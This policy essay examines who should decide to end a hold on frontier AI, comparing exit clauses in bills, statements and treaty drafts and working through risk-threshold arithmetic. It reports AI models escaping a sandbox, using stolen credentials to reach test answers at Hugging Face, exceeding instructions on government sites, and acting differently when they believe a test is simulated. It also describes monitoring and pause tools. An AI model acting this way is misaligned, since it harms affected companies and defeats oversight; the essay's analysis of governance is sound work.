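# Who should decide to resume frontier AI development: democratic legitimacy and technical expertise

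## What a hold on frontier AI is and what ending one involves

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The same system can write software, answer medical questions and act as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Alignment is the work of getting such a system to act as its developers and users intend. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes misalignment as a gap between what a system does and what its developers intended, and says the gap may stay hidden until the system gains more autonomy or capability.

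OpenAI disclosed a case of it in July 2026. According to Nolan, two of its models broke out of a closed environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test. The damage was slight. The fear is that a far more capable system could do the same, and it has grown because AI is doing more and more of the work of building its successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it could increase capabilities faster than anyone can check the results.

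One possible remedy is a capability hold: a binding or agreed halt to making AI systems more capable than a set level, while use and safety research continue. The argument for it is about time. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, states it bluntly: safety work takes time, and if people don't have enough of it at each stage to make sure that the next stage's AIs won't destroy humanity, then humanity will be destroyed. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.)

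Some people would set the hold at the level where AI already helps with safety research but can't yet cause a catastrophe. A hold much below that level would achieve little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive or cheat in any significant way, so researchers could have learned little about alignment from them. Current models do behave in these ways, and they can also do some of the research themselves, which helps because, as Carlsmith notes, human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. But there may be little room between useful and dangerous, since a system that does alignment research well can probably speed up AI research in general. A hold at that level would therefore need rules about what researchers do with the system, as well as a cap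 on its ability.

### Holds, bans and pacing

People often confuse pauses, bans and slowdowns, but they differ in whether anyone must later decide to restart. A permanent ban has no planned end, so restarting would mean repealing it. Pacing slows capability gains without stopping them, so there is nothing to restart. Under a capability hold, gains stop but everyone expects them to resume, so someone must eventually make a resumption decision, which is the decision that the hold may end, wholly or in part. A partial ending might raise the permitted capability level by one step, or allow a more capable model but forbid its use in designing the next one.

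In practice the distinctions are unclear. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds" should depend on showing that sufficient safeguards are in place. If a company really had to stop at each threshold until it had shown this, it would go through a series of short holds, each with its own resumption decision. Downes (2026) quotes the proposal in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, and interprets it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Which reading is right depends largely on whether anyone outside the company could refuse permission to continue.

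### The situation in late 2026

No general hold is in force. Employees of the leading companies have asked for the means to slow down, the heads of those companies have said they favour a slower pace, and some companies have stopped training for short periods on their own.

The employees' request is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July and signed by 1,386 people, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories write that society may need "the option to buy time" and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberate pacing, but they don't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to "don't want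 a pause" but want to be able to have one later. The statement doesn't include a capability level, a trigger or an exit clause, which is the part of a law, treaty or proposal that sets out when a hold ends and who declares it over.

On 12 September the heads of the biggest laboratories went further. Within nine hours, Amodei called for slower development and Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks, a former Trump official, replied that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

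None of this amounts to support for a hold. By the end of November, Amodei (2026) still described a stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The US government is even less keen on a hold. President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The accord that he and six AI companies signed a few days later covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead,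 projecting optimism and self-policing.

The companies' own stoppages have been brief. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that this was a good first step but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". OpenAI stopped again in late September. Anthropic has since delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It will also try waiting 14 days between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using that model to improve later ones. Each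 of these steps binds only the company that takes it. In early December, the two companies were sharing data on how fast their models improve but disagreed about how to measure it and when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026).

So ending a general hold is, for now, a hypothetical problem. It is still worth working on early, because companies and governments considering joining a hold will want to know how they would get out of it.

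### Why ending a hold is different from starting one

A worry is enough to start a hold. OpenAI halted training in September only hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites, and nobody first had to estimate the probability of a disaster. To end a hold responsibly, somebody has to find that going further is safe. That finding concerns systems more capable than any that exist, so the evidence has to come from weaker systems, and the decider has to judge how far it carries over.

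Alignment evidence consists of tests, measurements and arguments that bear on whether an AI system will act as its developers and users intend. This evidence can be misleading. In one of Anthropic's summer incidents, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan reports Anthropic's explanation that the model continued to treat its environment as a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet. If a model's behaviour depends on whether it treats its environment as simulated or real, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it seems of how the model will behave in real use.

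A safety case is a structured written argument, supported by such evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might argue, for instance, that a new model is safe enough for research inside the company because monitoring would catch any attempt to escape. The developer could cite a tool like the one OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Nolan, that tool is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. A sceptical reader would want to know what the tool fails to detect, and how much a more capable model could do in half an hour.

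Lifting a hold is also hard to undo. A developer can shelve a model, as OpenAI did in July when it deactivated and encrypted the unreleased one that had taken part in the break-in, but its researchers keep what they learned while making it. Carlsmith points out that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor or prevent than access to computing power, and that better algorithms let any computing power outside the rules do more. A second hold, after a mistaken resumption, would probably be harder to enforce than the first. But delay also does irreversible harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and in any long hold some people will be in that position.

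Competition makes a hold hard to start and easy to end. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that everyone may be safer if all the laboratories slow down together, but any one that slows alone risks defeat. Anthropic had once pledged to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* gives part of the reasoning, from an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Starting a general hold means overcoming that pressure at every company at once. When the hold ends, each company has a reason to use the chips and ideas it has stored up before its rivals use theirs. Carlsmith counts such an "overhang", a backlog of progress that arrives faster than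 society can adapt to it, among the dangers of restraint. A decision to allow one careful step could therefore lead to much faster development than intended.

Halting development and approving more of it also need different institutions. Carlsmith calls these "red-lighting" and "green-lighting", and expects green-lighting to be harder for countries to coordinate. Inspectors who must approve a new model may need to see algorithms and other secrets that its owners don't want to share, while inspectors who check only that nobody is training a larger model may not need to know how the model works. Governments could agree to halt now and decide later how to end the halt, but Carlsmith warns that they might soon need to address green-lighting if the halt doesn't fully stop progress.

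### Four questions inside one decision

The decision on whether to resume can be yes, no, or yes up to a certain level, but whoever makes it has to answer four questions, and the same people aren't necessarily good at answering all of them.

1. What does the evidence show? This is largely a matter of fact, and specialists have an advantage in it, though the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over how to measure progress suggests that specialists won't always agree.
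2. How much risk is acceptable? Two people could accept the same estimate of the chance of catastrophe and still differ over whether it is low enough. No test of an AI system can settle that.
3. Who bears the risk? A catastrophe could reach people in countries that have no frontier AI company, and children who have no vote anywhere. People who are waiting for the benefits of better AI bear the cost of continued delay.
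4. Who may answer for them? This is a question of legitimacy, the property of a decision procedure that gives people who dislike its result a reason to accept it.

At present, a company that stops training answers all four questions itself. When OpenAI paused in September, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the decision to OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the industry to police itself, and points out that Anthropic, whose chief executive was proposing the rules, was also winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company with such interests may still be right about the technical questions, but everyone else has a reason to want someone other than the company to decide.

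There are several ways to decide whether to end a hold. A legislature could vote on it. A referendum would put the question to all voters. A citizens' assembly, a body of ordinary people chosen by lottery, would hear evidence, deliberate and then recommend or decide. An expert body of appointed specialists would examine the safety case and rule on it. Under double approval, the hold would end only if an expert body certified safety and a public body also agreed.

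## Whom current proposals would let decide

Campaigners and legislators have put far more work into how to stop AI development than into how to restart it. None of the main proposals would put the resumption decision to a referendum or a citizens' assembly. Various proposals would give it to Congress, a new government department, the secretary of homeland security, a coalition of governments or the AI companies, while the best-known proposal doesn't assign it to anyone in particular.

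Some of these proposals would halt something other than capability gains, such as data centre construction, but their exit clauses raise the same problems as an exit clause for a capability halt. Under most of the proposals, the halt continues if nobody acts, so people who want to resume have to get a decision made, and supporters of the halt only have to block or delay it.

### A statement with two conditions

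The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, national security adviser to Barack Obama. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", by which they mean AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and until the plan also has "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the one-sentence statement in full.

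The proposal defines neither condition and appoints nobody to judge whether they have been met. A scientific consensus might mean nearly all alignment researchers or a large majority of computer scientists. Many of the people who know most about these systems work for companies that want to build them. Because the proposal uses the word "will", scientists would have to agree that superintelligence will be built safely, which is more than agreeing that it can be. A researcher who thinks the technical problem is solved, but expects a company in a hurry to skip the precautions, couldn't honestly join that consensus.

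Public buy-in is even vaguer. The Institute published an American poll alongside the statement, but a referendum or a legislative vote could also measure buy-in, and the results might differ even within the same month. It is also unclear which public counts, or whether an American company could proceed if only Americans agreed.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, described it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", and not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense. His description fits the first condition but not the second. If scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe but the public still didn't want it, perhaps because of lost jobs, the prohibition would stay. Bengio's comment that the public needs a much stronger say fits the statement's wording better.

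Even if both conditions held, somebody would still have to lift the prohibition, because the phrase "not lifted before" sets only the earliest point at which that may happen. The sentence implies two approvals but doesn't name who would give either. The omission is understandable, since a sentence that both Bannon and Rice could sign was unlikely to include a voting rule, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to turn the sentence into law.

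### A later Act of Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont quotes the statement in the opening findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March. He also quotes an open letter from March 2023, whose signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for "at least 6 months". With a fixed period, nobody has to decide when the pause ends, but it ends whether or not anyone has made the systems safe. The signatories also wrote that such decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders", but if the laboratories had paused voluntarily, those leaders would have decided what to do after the six months.

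Sanders's own bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States, with no time limit. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centres, so the bill would probably slow capability gains without stopping them. To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that meet a list of conditions, and one of those laws would have to end it expressly.

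The list requires the government to review and approve AI products before their release, to ensure among other things that they don't threaten "the future of humanity". Workers must benefit from the economic gains from AI, and policies must be in place to prevent job displacement. New data centres must create union jobs without subsidies and must not raise consumers' electricity bills or worsen climate change. The communities they affect must be able to approve or reject them.

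None of these conditions requires a finding that more capable AI is safe. Congress would have to create a system of review, but it could end the moratorium before reviewers had examined any models. The review would apply only to products before release, so a company might develop a dangerous model and use it internally without review. Conversely, Congress could have excellent evidence of safety and still be unable to meet the conditions because of electricity prices. Bundling these issues has a democratic justification, since people who bear a risk may fairly demand a share of the gains, but it would make the final vote a poor guide to what legislators think about alignment.

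The conditions also wouldn't bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without meeting them. The difficulty of passing any law would protect the moratorium more than the conditions would. Both houses would have to agree to repeal it, and a president who supported it could veto the repeal. In that case, 34 of the 100 senators could keep it in force by voting against an override.

After the moratorium ended, a community could still refuse a particular data centre. Foreign governments would have no say in when the moratorium ended, but they would have a strong reason to copy the American conditions, because the bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

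### A department that writes the rules

In September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The ban has no exit clause, so only repeal could end it.

A new federal regulator would end the pause, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar. The pause would last until the regulator was "up and running" and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives the same account for the Associated Press, which received the bill before other outlets. So does Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Both identify the regulator as a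 new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Once Congress had passed the bill, then, officials could end the pause without another vote. A board of AI experts would advise them but wouldn't decide. MeriTalk reported instead that the pause would last until Congress established safety rules.

So the pause would end once rules existed, whether or not anyone had found that more capable AI was safe. The department would judge safety later, one model at a time. According to Roll Call, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get the department's final approval before deploying it to the public. This division is sensible because officials can examine a particular system much more closely than AI in general. But a lot would depend on the department's secretary, whom the president would choose, subject to Senate confirmation. A president who wanted development to resume could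 press for short, permissive rules within months, and one who wanted the pause to last could leave the post empty.

When he announced the bill, Sen. Bernie Sanders said that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future" (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Americans would have some influence over the department through elections, but people in other countries would have none.

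The pause might also end without allowing much to resume. The bill would ban any system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that this would outlaw the leading laboratories' current models. The article, by Del Schlangen, is hostile to the bill, but on this point it relies on the sponsors' statement in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If Schlangen is right, the department could finish its rules and still be barred from approving any of those models. Only Congress could then decide to loosen the ban.

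The sponsors' definition of superintelligence is also broad. It includes systems that match human performance across a wide range of tasks, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence concerns systems that outperform everyone on most of those tasks.

The bill has lost at least one possible supporter because it sets no condition for ending the ban. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. But *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) opposes a permanent ban. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which Reason reports he hopes might attract Republicans. He described it as a restriction until there is better control of the situation.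 Someone would still have to declare that condition met.

### The secretary of homeland security

The AI Kill Switch Act would let a single official, the secretary of homeland security, order a slowdown or shutdown of an individual system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes these provisions. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

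The power would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer didn't intend (Rozen, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). Lieu, who has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants the bill passed before the new Congress meets in January (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

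Presumably the secretary who gave an order would also lift it. The main question would be whether the developer had fixed the fault, which is much narrower than whether the whole field may move on to more capable systems. Giving one official the power to act makes sense in an emergency, when hours matter, but less sense for a decision to resume. By then there is time to consult scientists and the public, and companies that want to restart may put heavy pressure on the official.

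One stop and restart has already happened. In summer 2026, users lost access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later regained it. The episode is a weak precedent for ending a capability hold because it suspended access to existing models, not the development of new ones. People deciding whether to end a hold can't test the models that would follow it, as they could when deciding whether to restore an existing model.

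### Companies and their evaluators

Other proposals would leave much of the decision with the developers. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, suggests a scheme based on tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a set of these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers hear about the result and pause related work too. Researchers then analyse the capability and put precautions in place, and developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

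Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of pausing, and who decides depends on which one the developers adopt. In the first, pausing would be voluntary and enforced only by public pressure, so a developer could easily end its pause for the wrong reasons, such as growing tired of it. In the second, developers would agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they would all submit their models to a single auditor. In the fourth, the law would require the tests and the pauses.

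One big advantage of thresholds over the vaguer conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence is that people can set them before any company has an expensive model awaiting permission, when it is easier to be strict. But the thresholds have to cover dangers that testers may not have seen before. If a model met every threshold but behaved alarmingly in some new way, someone would need the authority to continue the pause.

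Amodei proposed something looser in his September essay. Companies would go on training models but take "adequate time" to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains models as well as the finished models.
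2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of verifying that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei's second essay outlines a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep recursive self-improvement from running its full course, and would pace frontier development.

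Without a hold there would be no exit clause, but someone would repeatedly have to make similar, smaller decisions, such as whether a company had taken enough time over a model or when to raise a speed limit. Evaluators could supply evidence for these decisions, but they couldn't settle how much risk to accept. In September Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how AI is used and that pacing would allow time for public deliberation, but he didn't give that deliberation any power to stop or restart development. In November he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. That would leave the company to judge when it believed safe AI was possible again.

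The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the standards would be high enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he calls even the best practice that Anthropic hopes its rivals will copy "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a company's next model might be dangerous even if evaluators truthfully confirmed that the company had followed the rules.

Mowshowitz does support Amodei's proposal that federal law mainly set minimum requirements, with US states free to go further in most areas. A state might then impose its own hold, with a separate exit clause, and companies working there would have to satisfy both the state and the federal government.

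### Governments acting together

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone could use to train an AI system and prohibit research towards superintelligence. Because the members wouldn't trust one another, they would track AI chips and verify how they were used. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

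This is closer to a capability hold than anything now before Congress. The halt is meant to last until AI development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe, including human extinction, war between states and misuse. This demanding test covers politics as well as engineering, because even a reliably aligned system could lead to war if one government expected it to give another a decisive advantage.

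The member governments would ultimately decide. Under ordinary treaty law, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all consent, but in practice the United States and China would matter most. If either refused to resume, the other would have to accept the delay or break the agreement. People would take part only through their influence over their own governments, and that influence is considerably weaker in China than in the United States.

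### The exit clauses compared

The Kill Switch Act entries in the table are inferences from the powers that the bill would give the secretary.

| Proposal | What stops | Who could end the halt | What they would have to find | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing (2023) | Research and development related to a dangerous capability | Developers, with an auditor or the law involved in some versions | Developers have reached safety thresholds | The pause continues, unless a developer leaves a voluntary scheme |
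| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Development of superintelligence | Nobody specified | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in | The prohibition continues |
| Draft international agreement (2025) | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Member governments | AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks | The halt continues |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (2026) | Building and upgrading of AI data centres | Congress, by passing a new law | Laws on product review, workers and data centres are in place | The moratorium continues |
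| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | A particular AI system | The secretary of homeland security | The developer has the system under control | The order stands |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026), pause | Advanced AI development | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, without a further vote in Congress | Safety rules and a model review process exist | The pause continues |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026), ban | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | Congress, by repeal | No finding would end it | The ban continues |
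| Amodei's principles (2026) | Nothing, but progress slows | No halt to end | Companies have taken adequate time over safety, as evaluators confirm | Development continues within the speed limits |

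## Why "safe enough" is partly a judgement of value

Under the treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the halt would last until AI development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. Taken literally, the halt could last forever, because nobody can show that a risk is zero. In practice, somebody would have to choose a risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still allow development to resume. Researchers can improve their estimate of the probability of catastrophe by running more tests, but the threshold depends on how much people want what better AI might bring and how bad they think the catastrophe would be.

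### The simplest rule

Call the probability of catastrophe p. Let B be the benefit if resuming goes well and L the loss if it goes badly, both compared with keeping the hold. Resuming brings B with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so on average it is worth

(1 − p)B − pL

which is more than zero when

p < B/(B + L).

The threshold is 1% if L is 99 times B and 0.01% if L is 9,999 times B.

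Now suppose two legislators read the same safety case and both come away thinking that p is 0.5%. The one who puts L at 99 times B votes to resume. The one who puts it at 9,999 times B votes against, and would go on voting against until p had fallen to a fiftieth of that estimate. They don't disagree about AI systems at all. (Real experts disagree widely about p as well, which is a separate problem.)

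B and L are partly matters of fact, such as whether AI would really cure Alzheimer's disease. But someone also has to decide how much each outcome matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) lists some of the "thorny normative judgments" involved, including how much to value a human life, how much to value future generations, and how cautious to be when uncertainty is high. The rule above includes one such judgement, since it treats a 1% chance of losing everything as exactly a hundredth as bad as losing everything. Anyone who thinks that isn't cautious enough can use a larger L.

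### What another year is worth

The rule compares resuming now with never resuming, but people in a hold can usually wait and reconsider later. If another year of safety work would cut p from 2% to 1.5%, waiting would improve the expected outcome by about 0.5% of L. (The exact figure is 0.5% of B + L, because a lower p also makes the benefit more likely, but the difference is small when L is much larger than B.) Waiting is worthwhile if this gain is greater than the loss from a year's delay.

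If the year's delay loses 0.1% of L, waiting saves five times what it loses. If the delay loses 1% of L, waiting loses twice what it saves, so it is better to resume at 2%.

So a risk can be below the threshold and still be worth reducing before resuming. If L is 20 times B, the threshold is about 4.8%, and a p of 2% is well below it. But if another year of safety work would cut p to 1.5%, it would save 0.5% of L. If that year costs only 0.1% of L, resuming immediately would be a mistake. Safety work will probably have diminishing returns. If a second year would only cut p from 1.5% to 1.45%, it would save 0.05% of L, which is half its cost, and the hold should end. A decider therefore needs to know both p and how fast it is falling, and the rate may be even harder to estimate than p itself.

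The value of a year of safety research also depends on when it comes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets out a mathematical model in which safety knowledge loses value as AI systems change. In one version, it loses half its value with each unit of capability gained. Pausing early protects more of the development that follows, but less of what researchers learn will still apply to later systems. Pausing later may make the research more productive, because stronger models are available, but it leaves the earlier stages unprotected. Someone could therefore accept a risk they dislike and vote to resume for one step, because they expect a year of research at the next capability level to achieve more than a year at this one.

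### People waiting for cures and people not yet born

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) calculates the highest acceptable risk of failure if only people alive today count. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that with a successful superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Success would then give the average person 1,360 extra years and failure would take away 40, so building superintelligence raises life expectancy if the chance of failure is below 1,360/1,400, or about 97%. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient.

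Including future generations changes the result enormously, but the direction of the change depends on how success would affect them. The table extends Bostrom's calculation to a hypothetical future in which humanity would otherwise last another 135,000 years at its present size. B and L are measured in years of life per person alive today.

| Who counts, and what success brings | B | L | Threshold |
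|---|---|---|---|
| Living people, who gain 1,360 years each | 1,360 | 40 | 97% |
| Living people, who gain 20 years each | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Living people, who gain 1,360 years each, and future people, who gain nothing | 1,360 | 135,040 | 1% |
| Living people, who gain 1,360 years each, and future people, whose lives become twice as good | 136,360 | 135,040 | 50% |

Caring about future people makes the loss from waiting relatively small, though, as the last row shows, it doesn't guarantee a low threshold. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or a little under 0.8% of everyone alive. Suppose that only living people count and that a successful AI would have saved everyone who dies during a year's wait. Waiting then loses nearly 0.8% of the world's lives and saves half a percent of them, so resuming is better. But if AI would have saved only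 one in ten, because new drugs need trials and factories, the loss is under 0.08% and waiting is better. If 135,000 years of future people count too, even saving everyone who dies in a year is worth only about 0.008% of L, so it would be right to wait a year to cut p by a hundredth of a percentage point. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays could be best on such a view.

When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, and still counts only living people, the best delay is usually between zero and a few years. A long delay isn't worthwhile if safety improves very quickly, because it isn't needed, or very slowly, because it achieves little. Discounting future years at 3% a year lengthens the best delay, because centuries of extra life then count for less against the risk of dying soon. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for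 some months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the real system.

He also finds that people's interests conflict. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failure and less time to wait, so they gain from an earlier launch, while young, comfortable people gain from a later one. Giving extra weight to whoever is worst off mostly shortens the delay further. Any single threshold therefore favours some of these groups over others.

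Some readers hated the paper. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, a 58-year-old mathematician, calls its position accelerationist and, in present circumstances, abhorrent. On Bostrom's reckoning, narrow self-interest should make someone his age more impatient than most, but he is worried about AI killing him before he reaches 65. Another reader replied online that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years each. That is correct, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Few people would take that deal, even though humanity would survive it, which suggests that most people don't judge such choices by adding up years of life.

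In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered. The paper is better read as showing how much its conclusions depend on that choice. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which is earlier and simpler, found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who care about their own survival should accept higher risks. It also concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, since such actors might launch AGI as soon as the risk was low enough for them.

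### Whether scientists can leave the values to others

All this seems to suggest a neat division of labour, in which scientists estimate p and the public or its representatives set the threshold. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave an argument against divisions of that kind. It runs as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
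2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one might be wrong.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious, in an ethical sense, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner's example is the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient. People would want a lot of evidence before accepting that, because a mistake could kill someone. Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, which bears on how much evidence to demand. An expert who certifies that a new AI system is safe has accepted a hypothesis in Rudner's sense, and so has decided how much doubt is tolerable.

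Jeffrey denied the first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists should say how probable each hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. One reason is that a single finding may inform many decisions with very different stakes, so no single standard of proof could suit them all. A 1% chance that a model would escape its controls might be tolerable for a week of closed testing by people who could switch it off, but too high to justify ending a hold.

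Rudner anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports that p is 0.5% has accepted the hypothesis that p is 0.5%, and needed enough evidence for that too. His argument isn't fully convincing, because people can report how confident they are without first proving a theory about their own confidence.

Heather Douglas made a better case in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She looked at what happens before anyone calculates a probability, using studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists had to decide which borderline slides of rat livers showed tumours. Counting doubtful slides as cancer risked exaggerating the danger, while leaving them out risked missing it. *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence* makes the general point that the weighing of possible errors "occurs in the very formulation of the evidence".

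Alignment researchers make the same sort of choice. Suppose a team reads the logs of 1,000 test runs and finds two clear attempts to evade oversight and eight ambiguous ones, where the model may have misunderstood its instructions. The rate of bad behaviour is 0.2% or 1%, depending on whether the team counts the eight. The team also has to decide how much to trust the 990 good runs, given that the model may have suspected a test, and how to extrapolate to a more capable system. If the team leans towards caution each time, its p could easily be ten times that of an equally competent team that leans the other way.

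Jeffrey's defenders can answer that the team should publish both rates. It should, and doing the same for the few choices that matter most would help whoever sets the threshold. But there are too many choices to report every combination. If the team gives a range that allows for all of them, it may conclude that p is between 0.01% and 20%, which is probably true but doesn't tell a legislature whether p is below its threshold of 1%. To give a narrower range, the researchers have to make some of the choices themselves.

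The philosopher Isaac Levi raised a different objection to Rudner, arguing that we need values of this kind to decide how to act but not to decide what to believe. Even if he is right, issuing an official safety certificate is an action whenever the law requires one to end a hold. Jeffrey's division of labour is still a good aim. It works best if the experts only report on the risk, show which assumptions most affected their estimate, and face challenge from a second team with different interests.

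### How much risk people say they would accept

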